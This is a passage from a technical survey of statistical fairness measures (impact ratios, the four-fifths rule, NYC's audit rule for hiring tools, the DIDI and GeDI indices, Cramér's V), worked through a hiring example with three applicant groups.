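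Requiring both ratios to pass does not necessarily solve this. Menon and Williamson proposed such a test in 2018, according to *Statistical Guarantees for Fairness Aware Plug-In Algorithms* (Khurana, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2021). It is meant to stop a model from satisfying the 0.8 minimum by heavily favouring the disadvantaged group, which the minimum alone allows because the ratio has no upper limit. The test divides the disadvantaged group's rate by the other group's, first for favourable outcomes and then for unfavourable ones, and requires both results to exceed the threshold. The background check passes the test, with results of 0.90 / 0.98 = 0.92 and 0.10 / 0.02 = 5. It would fail if women passed at 98 per cent and men at 90, because the second result would then be 0.2. To detect the disparity in either direction, an analyst has to divide the smaller failure rate by the larger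 one.

### A test on artificial data

Žliobaitė compared the measures on artificial data in which she set the amount of discrimination. Each dataset had 10,000 people with random scores and random group membership. To create 50 per cent discrimination, she picked half the people at random and reassigned their groups so that the highest scorers among them belonged to the regular group and the lowest scorers to the protected one. She then gave the favourable label to the top scorers in the whole dataset. She varied the size of the protected group and the share of favourable labels, and averaged 100 runs for each setting. She considered a measure good if it returned the amount of discrimination she had put in, whatever the other settings.

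The normalised difference matched the true level of discrimination. The plain rate difference was close to it when the groups and labels were balanced, but could be far too low otherwise. With 90 per cent of people in the protected group and 90 per cent of labels favourable, the plain difference was close to zero even when discrimination was almost total. If everyone in the regular group succeeds, 80 of every 90 protected people still succeed, so the gap is only 0.11.

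The ratios had the opposite problem when favourable labels were rare. With 10 per cent favourable labels and 90 per cent of people in the protected group, they indicated severe discrimination where there was almost none. In this setting, her procedure at 10 per cent discrimination produces rates of about 0.19 and 0.09, an impact ratio of 0.47. She also tested the elift, which divides a group's rate by the rate for everyone. It was steadier than the other ratios but could still greatly exaggerate discrimination when the labels were unbalanced. All the ratios also give unequal-looking scores, such as 0.5 and 2, to equal disparities in opposite directions. She therefore recommended the normalised difference, accepted the plain difference for balanced data, and advised against ratios.

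However, her definition of discrimination strongly favours the normalised difference in this experiment. Her 50 per cent dataset is half data with the largest possible gap and half data with no gap, so its rate difference is about half of d_max, and dividing by d_max must return about 50 per cent.

A different definition would favour a different measure. Suppose an employer halves the chances of every applicant from the protected group, from 10 per cent to 5. The impact ratio is 0.5 whatever the makeup of the pool, but the normalised difference is 0.47 if the protected group is a tenth of the applicants and 0.09 if it is nine-tenths. The results show how far the measures move with group sizes and base rates, which matters when comparing datasets, but which measure is correct depends on what counts as the same amount of discrimination in two different pools.

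### Choosing the outcome, the reference group and the summary

The choices an analyst makes before applying any of these formulas can matter more than the formula. The choice of favourable outcome alone decides whether group B looks worse off than group A, because B's impact ratio against A is 0.5 for office jobs, 1 for any offer and 2 for warehouse jobs.

The reference group matters as much. Group C's rate for office jobs is 0.20, and its impact ratio could be any of these:

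| Reference for group C | Office-job rate of the reference | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Everyone else | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| The whole pool, including C | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Group B | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Including C in its own reference pulls the ratio towards 1, and the effect grows with the size of C. Feldman and colleagues choose one default group, normally the majority, and compare every other group with it. The Uniform Guidelines use the group with the highest rate. The two methods agree for office jobs, where the largest group, A, also has the highest rate. They would differ if a small group had the highest rate, because comparing every group with the majority would not show the majority's disadvantage.

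With more than two groups, the analyst must also decide how many comparisons to make and how to combine them. Žliobaitė describes three schemes. For k groups, comparing every pair takes k(k − 1) / 2 comparisons, comparing each group with everyone else takes k, and comparing each group with a regular group takes k − 1. That is 3, 3 and 2 comparisons for three groups, and 105, 15 and 14 for fifteen. Based on conversations with legal experts, she recommends reporting the worst result. She mentions a sum weighted by group size as an alternative.

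Averaging can hide a large gap. For offers of any kind, the rate differences from A are 0 for B and 0.20 for C. B has three times as many applicants as C, so the average difference weighted by applicants is 0.05. The impact ratios are 1 and 0.67, with a weighted average of 0.92 and an unweighted average of 0.83. Both averages are above four-fifths, although C's own ratio is well below it. Reporting the worst result avoids this problem, but the more groups an analyst compares, the more likely it is that at least one will show a large gap by chance.

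### Whether a high score is good or bad

Authors often call the impact ratio itself "disparate impact", so, oddly, a low value of "disparate impact" means that a dataset has disparate impact. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2020) uses the name this way in a study of the Adult income dataset, which researchers widely use to test fairness methods. The dataset contains records on about 48,000 people from a 1994 US census database, and its label shows whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

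Besse and colleagues used the counts in each cell to divide the share of high earners among women by the share among men. The ratio was 0.360, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.343 to 0.377, which allows for chance variation in the sample. The ratio for people who were not white compared with white people was 0.601 (0.566 to 0.635). Both intervals are far below 0.8. About 24 per cent of the people in the dataset were high earners, which implies rates of roughly 30 per cent for men and 11 per cent for women. The difference between these rates is about 0.20. Groups A and C have the same difference for offers of any kind, but their ratio is 0.67.

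The label is a fact about each person's income, so the ratio describes the labour market of 1994 rather than any single employer's or lender's decisions. Besse and colleagues treat the data as a stand-in for lending data, since a bank could use predicted income to assess credit risk.

Their wording shows how easy it is to confuse the direction of the index. They state that a smaller index means stronger discrimination. They later describe a model's predictions as having "smaller disparate impact" than the real incomes, and then explain why the impacts of the predictions are "higher". They use both words to mean that the gap had widened.

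Other authors invert the formulas themselves. Feldman and colleagues use both the ratio and its inverse, so 0.5 and 2 can describe the same data. Žliobaitė's formula for the odds ratio gives larger values for stronger discrimination, but she lists 0 as the value for maximum discrimination, which is correct only for the inverse. For office jobs, the inverse of the odds ratio is 0.375, which happens to equal the normalised difference. The sign of the rate difference varies too. Khurana and colleagues subtract the advantaged group's rate from the disadvantaged group's, so discrimination gives a negative number, while Žliobaitė subtracts the other way round.

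Users need to know which of the two conventions their software follows. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) introduced an open-source toolkit, AIF360, with fairness measures for both datasets and models. The user specifies the favourable label and which groups are privileged and unprivileged, and each measure returns a single number for that comparison. The disparate impact function divides the unprivileged group's rate of favourable labels by the privileged group's, and the statistical parity difference is the unprivileged rate minus the privileged one. With office jobs as the favourable label, A as the privileged group, and B and C together as the unprivileged group, the results are 0.5 and −0.20.

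López, Delgado-Santos and colleagues (2026), in *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me*, examined Spanish recordings that a company uses to train devices to recognise a spoken wake-up phrase, each labelled by whether it contains the phrase. They define disparate impact as the usual ratio of rates and report the ratio for the most unequal pair of groups in each attribute, which is 0.717 for sex, 0.680 for age and 0.169 for accent. They call this the "maximum ratio", but the most unequal pair has the lowest ratio when the disadvantaged group's rate is the numerator.

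They also interpret the figure for sex as showing that male speakers are over-represented, which is a statement about group size. The training and validation data contain 2,131 recordings of women and 2,974 of men, and 2,131 / 2,974 is also 0.717. This suggests that the published scores mostly reflect how many recordings each group supplied rather than how often those recordings contain the phrase. Doubling the number of women's recordings, with the same share containing the phrase, would change a ratio of counts but not a ratio of rates.

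### New York City's audit rule

Since 5 July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the impact ratio as a category's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected category, so the ratio is never above 1. The auditor calculates it separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The employer must publish the rates and ratios along with the number of applicants.

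The department illustrates the rule with invented data on a tool that screens résumés. The tool selects 48 per cent of men and 47 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.98. The lowest ratio by race and ethnicity is 0.84, for black applicants compared with white applicants. The lowest ratio for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity is 0.79, for Native American women compared with white men. The tool selected 7 of the 17 Native American women and 52 per cent of white men. Selecting one more of these women would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The auditor may leave a category out of the ratio calculation if it makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as long as the published summary explains why and gives the category's numbers. The 17 women are under 1 per cent of the 2,571 applicants, so the auditor could omit the only ratio below four-fifths.

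When a tool gives each candidate a score instead of a decision, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of a category that scores above the median for all applicants. In the department's second example, a tool that scores "culture fit", the lowest ratio is 0.82 by sex, 0.58 by race and ethnicity, and 0.33 among combinations of the two, where 3 of 12 Asian women scored above the median against 12 of 16 Hispanic men. With the median, the auditor doesn't need to know the employer's cut-off, but the result can be misleading if the employer interviews only the top few candidates. Groups that are equally likely to score above the median can have very different chances of reaching the top 5 per cent.

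The rule sets no passing mark. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, the law does not require an employer to act on a poor result, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply. Auditors may not use software to guess applicants' race or sex. If real data are too scarce for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, but the department has not specified what counts as significant.

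For tools that sort people into classes, such as leadership styles, the auditor repeats the calculation for every class. This avoids the need to choose a favourable outcome. If a tool had sorted the 1,000 applicants into office job, warehouse job and no offer, the auditor would divide each group's share by the largest share in that column:

| Group | Office job | Warehouse job | No offer |
|---|---|---|---|
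| A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The first two columns show a difference between A and B that the rate for any offer does not show. The third column is misleading if the reader takes 1.00 as a good score. Group C has 1.00 because the company rejected its applicants most often, and A and B have 0.67 because it rejected theirs less often.

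## The Disparate Impact Discrimination Index

New York's method produces nine impact ratios for the hiring data, one for each pair of group and label. The Disparate Impact Discrimination Index (DIDI) of Aghaei and colleagues combines the same nine comparisons into one number. It is the sum of the absolute differences between each label's share in the whole dataset and its share in each group. The index is 0 if every group has the same label distribution, and it rises as the distributions differ more. A high DIDI is therefore a bad result, whereas bad impact ratios are usually low.

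### The formula and the hiring data

Write n for the number of people in the dataset, n(y) for the number with label y, n(g) for the number in group g, and n(y, g) for the number in group g who have label y. The formula, which is Definition 2.2 in the paper, is

DIDI = Σ | n(y) / n − n(y, g) / n(g) |

where the sum runs over every pair of label and group, and the vertical bars mean that minus signs are dropped. The first fraction is the overall share P(y) and the second is the group's share P(y | g), so the index adds up the amounts by which the equations of Definition 2.1 fail.

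The calculation needs only a table of counts with one row per group. Dividing each count by its row total gives the group's shares, and dividing each column total by the number of people gives the overall shares. The index is the sum of the absolute differences between the group shares and the overall shares. If the groups are combinations of attributes, some may have no members and therefore no shares, so the sum has to skip them.

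The gaps for the 1,000 applicants are:

| Group | Office job | Warehouse job | No offer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Sum | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.80 |

The DIDI of the hiring data is 0.80. Group C contributes the most, mainly because the company rejected its applicants so often, and group B contributes more than group A. (The first two column sums equal the overall shares of office and warehouse jobs, but this is a coincidence.)

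Group B's score shows the main advantage of the index over a two-outcome measure. It reflects the steering of B's applicants to the warehouse, which the impact ratio for any offer did not. Half of B's 0.28 comes from its large share of warehouse jobs. If an analyst merges the two kinds of job into "any offer", B's contribution falls to 0.04, and that remains only because group C's low rate pulls the overall rate below B's. The index falls from 0.80 to 0.44. Merging labels can never raise the index, because a gap above the overall share in one label can cancel a gap below it in another.

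### What the number measures

Aghaei and colleagues state that a higher DIDI means more disparate impact and that 0 means none. The properties below follow from the formula.

Half of each group's contribution is the total variation distance between the group's label distribution and the overall one. Statisticians define this distance as half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are equal and 1 if they have no label in common. The DIDI is therefore twice the sum of these distances over the groups:

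DIDI = 2 × (0.08 + 0.14 + 0.18) = 0.80

The distance is also the smallest share of a group's members whose labels would have to change for the group's label proportions to match those of the whole dataset. In group C, the company would have to change the labels of 18 of the 100 applicants from rejection to an offer, 12 for the office and 6 for the warehouse. The halving is needed because each change reduces two gaps, one for the label the person loses and one for the label the person gains.

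With two groups and two labels, the index is twice the rate difference. Let p and q be the two groups' rates of favourable outcomes, and let w be the first group's share of the people. The overall rate is wp + (1 − w)q, so the first group's gap is (1 − w) × |p − q| and the second group's is w × |p − q|. These add up to |p − q|. The unfavourable label has the same gaps, so the total is 2|p − q|. Comparing group A with everyone else on office jobs gives rates of 0.40 and 0.20, a difference of 0.20 and a DIDI of 0.40.

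With two groups and two outcomes, the group sizes cancel out, and the index, like the rate difference, does not capture the ratio between the groups' acceptance rates. An employer who accepts 2 per cent of men and 1 per cent of women gets a DIDI of 0.02, and one who accepts 60 and 30 per cent gets 0.60, though both accept men at twice the rate of women.

The index's maximum depends on the number of groups. The overall distribution is a mixture of a group's distribution and everyone else's, so a group that makes up a share w of the people is at most 1 − w away from the overall distribution. Group A, for example, makes up 60 per cent of the applicants, so its distance from the whole pool is only 0.08, although its distance from the other applicants is 0.20. Adding 1 − w over K groups gives K − 1, since the shares add up to 1, and doubling this gives a limit of 2(K − 1).

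For three groups the limit is 4, so the hiring data's score is a fifth of the limit. A dataset reaches the limit only if no two groups share a label. This company could not reach it however it assigned its labels, because each group would need its own label and no label has exactly 600, 300 or 100 holders.

Copying every record in the dataset doubles every count in the formula and every total that divides it, so the index does not change. Detassis, Lombardi and Milano (2020), in *Teaching the Old Dog New Tricks*, write that the DIDI "scales with the number of examples", and give this as one reason for judging a model's index relative to that of its training data. But neither this formula nor their own version, which also uses shares, scales that way. The comparison with training data is still sensible, because the index has no natural scale. A value of 0.80 is a fifth of the maximum for three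 groups and two-fifths of the maximum for two, and there is no threshold like the four-fifths rule for deciding when a value is large.

### Group sizes and group boundaries

The index depends heavily on how the analyst defines the groups. If the analyst merges B and C, the combined group has shares of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45, and contributes 0.24. Group A still contributes 0.16, so the DIDI falls from 0.80 to 0.40 although nobody's result has changed. Dividing a group has the opposite effect. Splitting C into two halves with identical label distributions raises the index to 1.16, because each half contributes 0.36. The DIDIs of two datasets are comparable only if both have the same groups and the same labels.

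This happens because every group counts equally, whatever its size. In the hiring data, the 100 applicants in C contribute more than twice as much as the 600 in A. The effect is strongest for a group of one. Suppose one more person applies, the only member of a new group D, and gets an office job. The office job rate is then 100 per cent in D, against 32 per cent overall, so D contributes about 1.36 and the index rises from 0.80 to 2.16. If the person had been refused, D would still have contributed about 1.16.

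Weighting each group's contribution by its share of the people removes this sensitivity. The weighted index for the hiring data is

0.6 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.28 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.216

and the lone applicant in group D would add less than 0.002 to it. Splitting C into identical halves would not change it at all. The weighted index also has a simple interpretation. Half of it, 0.108, is the share of applicants who would need a different result for every group to match the overall shares, with the numbers of office and warehouse jobs held fixed. That is 108 people, of whom 48 are in group A, 42 in B and 18 in C.

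The disadvantage of weighting is that small groups have little effect on the index. Group C fares worst but supplies only a sixth of the weighted index. If the company had rejected all 100 of C's applicants, the unweighted DIDI would have doubled, from 0.80 to 1.60, while the weighted index would have risen only by half, from 0.216 to 0.324. Kearns and colleagues accept this disadvantage when they weight groups by size. Someone mainly worried about the treatment of small minorities has a reason to prefer the unweighted DIDI, but then needs a way to tell a real disparity from chance variation in a small group.

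The index also does not show who is at a disadvantage. Suppose the company had given office jobs to everyone it rejected and rejected everyone it gave office jobs. Group C would have gone from the worst results to the best, with 60 per cent of its applicants in the office, and the DIDI would still be 0.80. The formula does not distinguish good labels from bad ones, so it adds gaps in a desirable label to gaps in an undesirable one. An analyst who reports the DIDI should also print the table of gaps, with the minus signs left in.

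### Several attributes, and labels that are numbers

Researchers have used the name DIDI for formulas that give different results on the same data. Aghaei and colleagues sum over the combinations of all the protected attributes. Detassis and colleagues calculate a separate index for each attribute and add the results.

The joint and separate formulas give different results for the earlier example with four equal combinations of sex and race. Two combinations had a rate of 0.6 and two had a rate of 0.2, against 0.4 overall. Each combination therefore differs from the overall rate by 0.2 for each of the two labels, and the joint formula gives 4 × 2 × 0.2 = 1.6. The separate formula gives 0, because the rate is 0.4 for each sex and each race.

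The joint index can be smaller than the sum of the separate indices. Suppose every man in a dataset belongs to race 1 and every woman to race 2, in equal numbers, and the two groups' rates are 0.6 and 0.4. Only two combinations of sex and race have any members, and the joint index is 0.4. The separate formula counts the same gap once under sex and once under race, which gives 0.8. When attributes overlap this much, adding the separate indices exaggerates the disparity.

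The choice has not affected the published experiments with the DIDI, because each uses a single protected attribute and the two formulas are then identical. It would matter if the code were reused with more than one protected attribute.

For numerical labels, such as salaries, Aghaei and colleagues define the index as the sum, over the groups, of the absolute gap between the group's average label and the overall average. If the labels are 0 and 1, the average is the share of ones, so this version is exactly half the categorical one, which also counts the equal gaps for the zeros. With 1 for an office job and 0 for anything else, groups A, B and C have gaps of 0.08, 0.12 and 0.12, so the numerical DIDI is 0.32 and the categorical one is 0.64.

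An analyst can use the numerical version on the hiring data by assigning values to the labels. With the earlier values of 2 for an office job, 1 for a warehouse job and 0 for no offer, the groups averaged 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. The overall average is 0.90, so the index is 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.50. If the warehouse job is worth 2 and the office job 1, the index is 0.44. If both jobs are worth 1, it is 0.22. Doubling all the values doubles the index, so a DIDI for salaries in euros is not comparable with one for salaries in thousands of euros. Aghaei and colleagues note that researchers typically rescale such labels to lie between −1 and 1.

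### A penalty for decision trees

Aghaei and colleagues designed the index for training models as well as for describing data. Their models are decision trees, which sort people with a series of questions, such as whether an applicant has a diploma, and in the standard form give the same label to everyone who ends up at the same point. They look for the tree that minimises

share of wrong labels + λ × DIDI of the predicted labels

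where λ is a number that the user chooses. At λ = 0 only accuracy counts. At λ = 0.5, one more mistake per hundred people is worth making if it lowers the index by more than 0.02.

Most methods for growing a decision tree choose one question at a time and never revisit the choice. Aghaei and colleagues instead optimise the whole tree together, using a solver for mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems where some variables must be whole numbers. The DIDI suits such a solver because it can be written in linear form. Each group's size is fixed, so its share of a label is a sum of yes-or-no variables divided by a constant, and a pair of linear inequalities can replace each absolute value.

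Because the DIDI weights groups equally, a penalty on it tends to make the solver correct the smallest groups first, since each changed label moves their shares the most. Suppose a model can copy the company's 1,000 decisions exactly or change them one applicant at a time, and each change adds 0.001 to its error. Giving an office job to one rejected applicant from group C lowers the DIDI by 0.02, so it is worth doing once λ is above 0.05. Taking an office job away from one applicant in group A lowers the DIDI by only 0.0033, so λ has to be above 0.3. A user might want the smallest groups corrected first, but this order results from the arithmetic, not from a judgement about who has been wronged.

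In all their experiments, Aghaei and colleagues penalised a companion index for disparate treatment instead of the DIDI. That index compares the labels in each group with the labels overall among people whose other characteristics are similar. On three standard datasets, about credit card defaults, income and reoffending, their trees were more accurate than a form of logistic regression with a fairness penalty, and slightly more accurate than an earlier kind of fair tree. The solver took about four and a half to five hours per tree on average, while the logistic regression took less than 20 seconds. These results show that the optimisation method can work with an index of this kind, but not how much accuracy is lost by keeping the DIDI low.

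### A cap on the index

Detassis and colleagues tested that directly. They capped the DIDI of a model's predictions at a fifth of the DIDI of the training data, instead of using a penalty. Their method, Moving Targets, keeps the fairness rule out of the model's training. It first trains an ordinary model on the real labels. If the predictions break the cap, a solver searches for new labels that meet it while staying close to both the real labels and the predictions. The model then trains again on the new labels, and the cycle repeats, 15 times in these experiments. Since only the labels change, the method works with any kind of model.

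One experiment used the Adult income dataset with race as the protected attribute. A calculation made before training any model showed that the real data could meet the cap, an 80 per cent cut in the index, with under 1 per cent of the labels changed. The index's weighting probably explains why so few changes are enough. Most people in the dataset are white, so the other groups are small and a few changed labels greatly alter their shares.

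Real models did less well, because they cannot choose whose label to change. These are the results on the training data:

| Model and method | Accuracy | Within the cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, no constraint | 0.867 | No |
| Neural network, penalty that adjusts itself during training | 0.87 | No |
| Logistic regression, fixed penalty | 0.834 | No |
| Neural network, labels corrected once before training | 0.865 | Yes |
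| Neural network, Moving Targets | 0.841 | Nearly |
| Logistic regression, Moving Targets | 0.805 | Yes |
| Random forest, Moving Targets | 0.76 | Yes |

The best result came from the simplest approach, in which the solver corrected the labels once and the network trained on them. This met the cap and lowered accuracy by 0.002, while Moving Targets lowered the same kind of network's accuracy by 0.026. However, correcting the labels once did not work as well on several of the other datasets, where the constraint was an equal number of predictions in each class.

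About 24 per cent of the people in the Adult data were high earners, so a model that predicts a low income for everyone is right about 76 per cent of the time. Its DIDI is exactly 0, since every group gets the same prediction. The random forest's accuracy of 0.76 suggests that it met the cap by doing something close to this. The index cannot distinguish such a model from one that finds the high earners in every group.

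Detassis and colleagues suspect that the fixed penalty failed because it relied on an approximation of the DIDI. The index counts labels, so it jumps when a prediction changes, which is a problem for training methods that rely on smooth functions. For the logistic regression, Detassis and colleagues therefore replaced the predicted labels with the model's underlying scores, but equal average scores do not guarantee equal shares of labels. Aghaei and colleagues and Moving Targets both avoid the problem by using a solver that can handle whole numbers.

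All of these figures are for people in the training data. On people left out of training, the network's accuracy barely changed, but its constraint score was about one and a half times as high. The gap was much wider for a random forest that Detassis and colleagues allowed to fit the solver's corrected labels almost perfectly. The forest met the cap in training, but its constraint score was more than four times as high on new people, because it had mostly learned which individuals the solver had relabelled.

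Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi (2023), in *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML*, ran a similar test on the Adult data with sex as the protected attribute. They also set the cap at a fifth of the original value and used Moving Targets. The index is given here as a fraction of its value in the original data, and the last two columns are for people left out of the training:

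| Model | Index in training | Index on new people | Accuracy on new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, no constraint | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Random forest, capped | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Gradient boosting, no constraint | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Gradient boosting, capped | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| Neural network, no constraint | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.83 |
| Neural network, capped | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

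The capped neural network met the limit on new people without losing any accuracy, though its training took about 43 minutes instead of one. The random forest met the limit exactly on the training data but lost most of the improvement on new people. Gradient boosting, which combines many small trees, never met the limit but performed similarly on new people and on the training data. An auditor who calculated the DIDI only on the training data could not tell that the forest's result would not hold for new people.

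K. C. and Lee (2022), in *Iterative Supervised Learning for Regression with Constraints*, also capped the numerical version of the index at a fifth of its training value. They did this for three prediction tasks: the final grades of secondary school students, with sex as the protected attribute; violent crime rates in US communities, with race; and shoppers' spending in a Black Friday sale, with gender. Detassis and colleagues had no general proof that the cycle of correcting and retraining would converge. K. C. and Lee's main contribution was to change the correcting step, so that the solver aims at a single point on the line between the real labels and the predictions, and to prove that the cycle then converges to one answer.

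The proof requires the set of allowed predictions to be convex, meaning that the average of any two allowed predictions is also allowed. A cap on the numerical DIDI satisfies this because the index is a sum of absolute values of averages, so a mixture of two sets of predictions cannot have a higher index than both of them. A cap on the categorical DIDI does not, because no label lies halfway between an office job and no offer. The proof also requires the set of predictions the model can make to be convex. Detassis and colleagues had chosen not to assume this, because the models they were interested in do not satisfy it.

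### Age and other continuous attributes

The DIDI is calculated over groups, but some protected attributes are not divided into them. If a dataset records age in years, the formula treats each age as a separate group. Fifty different ages make fifty equally weighted groups, some perhaps with only two or three members, and the maximum DIDI is 98.

Sorting people into age bands is the obvious remedy, but the index then depends on the bands chosen. If an employer's applicants are spread evenly over the ages 20 to 59, and it makes offers to 60 per cent of those under 40 and 20 per cent of the rest, two bands that meet at 40 give a DIDI of 0.80. If the bands meet at 50 instead, the younger band includes some applicants with the lower offer rate, and the index falls to 0.53. Four ten-year bands give 1.60. Giuliani and colleagues tried different numbers of equally filled bands and found the method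 strongly sensitive to this choice and prone to fitting noise as the number of bands grew.

Their alternative is a family of indices called Generalized Disparate Impact (GeDI). The simplest member is the slope of the straight line that best fits the labels when they are plotted against the protected attribute, without its sign:

GeDI = | covariance of x and y / variance of x |

where x is the attribute and y is the label, written as a number. If x is age and y is 1 for an offer and 0 for a rejection, a value of 0.01 means that each extra year of age goes with a change of one percentage point in the offer rate.

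The GeDI generalises the DIDI because the two agree when there are only two groups. Let x = 1 for group A and x = 0 for everyone else, with y = 1 for an office job. The best-fitting line passes through the two groups' averages, so its slope is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20. The numerical DIDI is also 0.20, and the categorical one is 0.40. Giuliani and colleagues prove that, for any two groups, the GeDI equals the numerical DIDI and is half the categorical one. The factor of two cancels when a cap on the index is set as a fraction of its original value, so their results for sex in the Adult data also apply to the DIDI.

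A straight line misses some patterns. If an employer favours people in their forties over both younger and older applicants, the slope can be zero even though age matters a lot. The other members of the family instead fit a curve using functions that the user selects, such as age, its square and its cube, and add up the absolute values of the coefficients. Giuliani and colleagues recommend choosing functions that are relevant and easy to interpret, and adjusting their number to avoid fitting noise. This makes the choice explicit, whereas in other methods it is hidden in the settings of an algorithm. The value still depends on that choice, and also on the units. Measuring age in decades instead of years makes the slope ten times as large.

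Like the numerical DIDI, every GeDI index depends only on averages. If older employees' salaries are more spread out than younger employees' but have the same average, the difference in spread does not affect the index.

Capping the index was harder for age than for sex. When Giuliani and colleagues used five powers of age on the Adult data, uncapped models exaggerated the link between age and income, and the index for their predictions on new people was 3.6 to 4.1 times its value in the real data. Capping reduced this ratio to between 0.5 and 1.1, still well above the target of one fifth.

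### Use in 2025 and 2026

Few researchers have used the index outside the line of work from Aghaei and colleagues through Moving Targets to GeDI, and recent papers on the same problems tend to use other measures. Störck, Hinder and Hammer (2025), in *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods*, describe GeDI as one of two generalisations of demographic parity to continuous attributes. But they tested their own method on age and race with the other generalisation, which compares local averages of the predictions with the overall average, and with two further measures.

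In *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression*, Giuliani and Lombardi (2025), who helped develop GeDI, return to the correlation coefficient that GeDI was meant to complement. This coefficient transforms both the attribute and the label with whatever functions make them most strongly correlated, so it can detect differences in spread as well as in averages. It always lies between 0 and 1, which makes it easier to compare across datasets than the DIDI or GeDI. If the functions are unrestricted, it can find a perfect correlation in random data when every person has a different value of the attribute, so they limit the functions to polynomials, which GeDI also allows. On three datasets, including age and income in Adult, polynomials of about the third degree captured nearly all the correlation that higher degrees could find.

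The ratio remains common for categories. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (November 2026), a paper on fairness to combinations of protected attributes, defines disparate impact as the impact ratio between a subgroup and everyone else. It drops the four-fifths threshold and tests whether the ratio is 1, which, with two labels, is equivalent to a DIDI of 0 for that subgroup and the rest. The DIDI and the test treat nonzero gaps differently. The DIDI gives the only applicant in group D more weight than the other 1,000 combined, while a statistical test accounts for how little evidence one person's result provides.

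## Other measures of association between group and label

The DIDI adds up gaps between shares, so a group of one person counts as much as a group of 600. The usual statistical measures of association between two sets of categories give larger groups more weight. Most of them also have a fixed range, so a reader can tell whether a value is large without working out the maximum.

### Chi-squared and Cramér's V

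The chi-squared statistic compares each count in the table with the count that independence would produce:

χ² = Σ (actual count − expected count)² / expected count

The sum runs over every pair of group and label. Independence would give group A 192 office jobs and the company gave it 240, so that pair contributes 48² / 192 = 12.0. These are all nine contributions for the hiring data:

| Group | Office job | Warehouse job | No offer | Sum |
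|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.0 | 8.3 | 0.6 | 20.9 |
| B | 13.5 | 22.6 | 0.3 | 36.4 |
| C | 4.5 | 1.4 | 7.7 | 13.6 |
| Sum | 30.0 | 32.3 | 8.6 | 70.9 |

The statistic is 0 when the counts match independence exactly. It has no fixed upper limit, because copying every record in the dataset doubles it. Statisticians mostly use it to test whether chance could explain a table. To measure the size of a disparity, they divide it by the number of people, n, and then by the largest value that χ²/n can take in a table of that shape. The square root of the result is Cramér's V:

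V = √[ (χ² / n) / min(number of groups − 1, number of labels − 1) ]

For the hiring data, V is √(0.0709 / 2) = 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1. When there are as many groups as labels, V reaches 1 only if everyone in a group has the same label and no two groups share a label.

Writing χ²/n in terms of shares makes it easier to compare with the DIDI:

χ² / n = Σ P(g) × [P(y | g) − P(y)]² / P(y)

The DIDI adds up the same gaps that appear inside the square brackets, but here each gap is multiplied by the group's share of the people. Group C therefore accounts for 19 per cent of the chi-squared statistic but 45 per cent of the DIDI. Adding the lone applicant in group D raises the DIDI from 0.80 to 2.16 but raises V only from 0.188 to 0.191. Splitting C into identical halves does not change V.

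The formula also divides by P(y), which gives extra weight to gaps in rare labels. In the background check that 98 per cent of men and 90 per cent of women pass, with equal numbers of each, failing is rare and V is 0.17. If 54 per cent of men and 46 per cent of women passed, the gap would still be 0.08 and the DIDI would still be 0.16, but V would be 0.08. Squaring makes one large gap count for more than several small ones with the same total.

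### Comparing V across tables

V depends on the shape of the table, so two values may not be comparable even though V always lies between 0 and 1. Merging groups B and C lowers chi-squared from 70.9 to 52.2 because the merged table contains less information. But V rises from 0.19 to 0.23, because the divisor in the formula falls from 2 to 1 when there are only two groups.

Researchers partly allow for this when they describe a value as weak or strong. For tables with two groups or two labels, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues use the conventional cut-offs, where a V below 0.1 is weak, below 0.3 medium and below 0.5 strong. For larger tables they divide each cut-off by the square root of the divisor in the formula. The cut-offs for three groups and three labels are therefore 0.07, 0.21 and 0.35, which makes the association in the hiring data medium. A V of 0.25 would be strong in that table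 but medium in a table with two groups. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026), an audit of the fictional people that language models invent, normalises V again, on the grounds that raw values can mislead when tables differ in shape.

The table's totals limit V, just as they limit the rate difference. If group A had received all 320 office jobs, V for office jobs, comparing A with everyone else, would be only 0.56. The actual V is 0.21, and dividing it by 0.56 gives 0.375, the same as the normalised difference.

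Tschuprow's T and Pearson's contingency coefficient are related to V and appear in the same literature. T replaces the smaller of the two terms in V's divisor with their geometric mean, so it equals V when there are as many groups as labels. Pearson's coefficient is √[χ² / (n + χ²)], which is 0.26 for the hiring data. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues print a minus sign in its denominator and give its maximum as 1. With the standard plus sign, it cannot exceed 0.82 for three groups and three labels.

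### Mutual information and the prejudice index

Mutual information measures how much knowing a person's group reduces uncertainty about their label. The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H(Y) = −Σ P(y) ln P(y)

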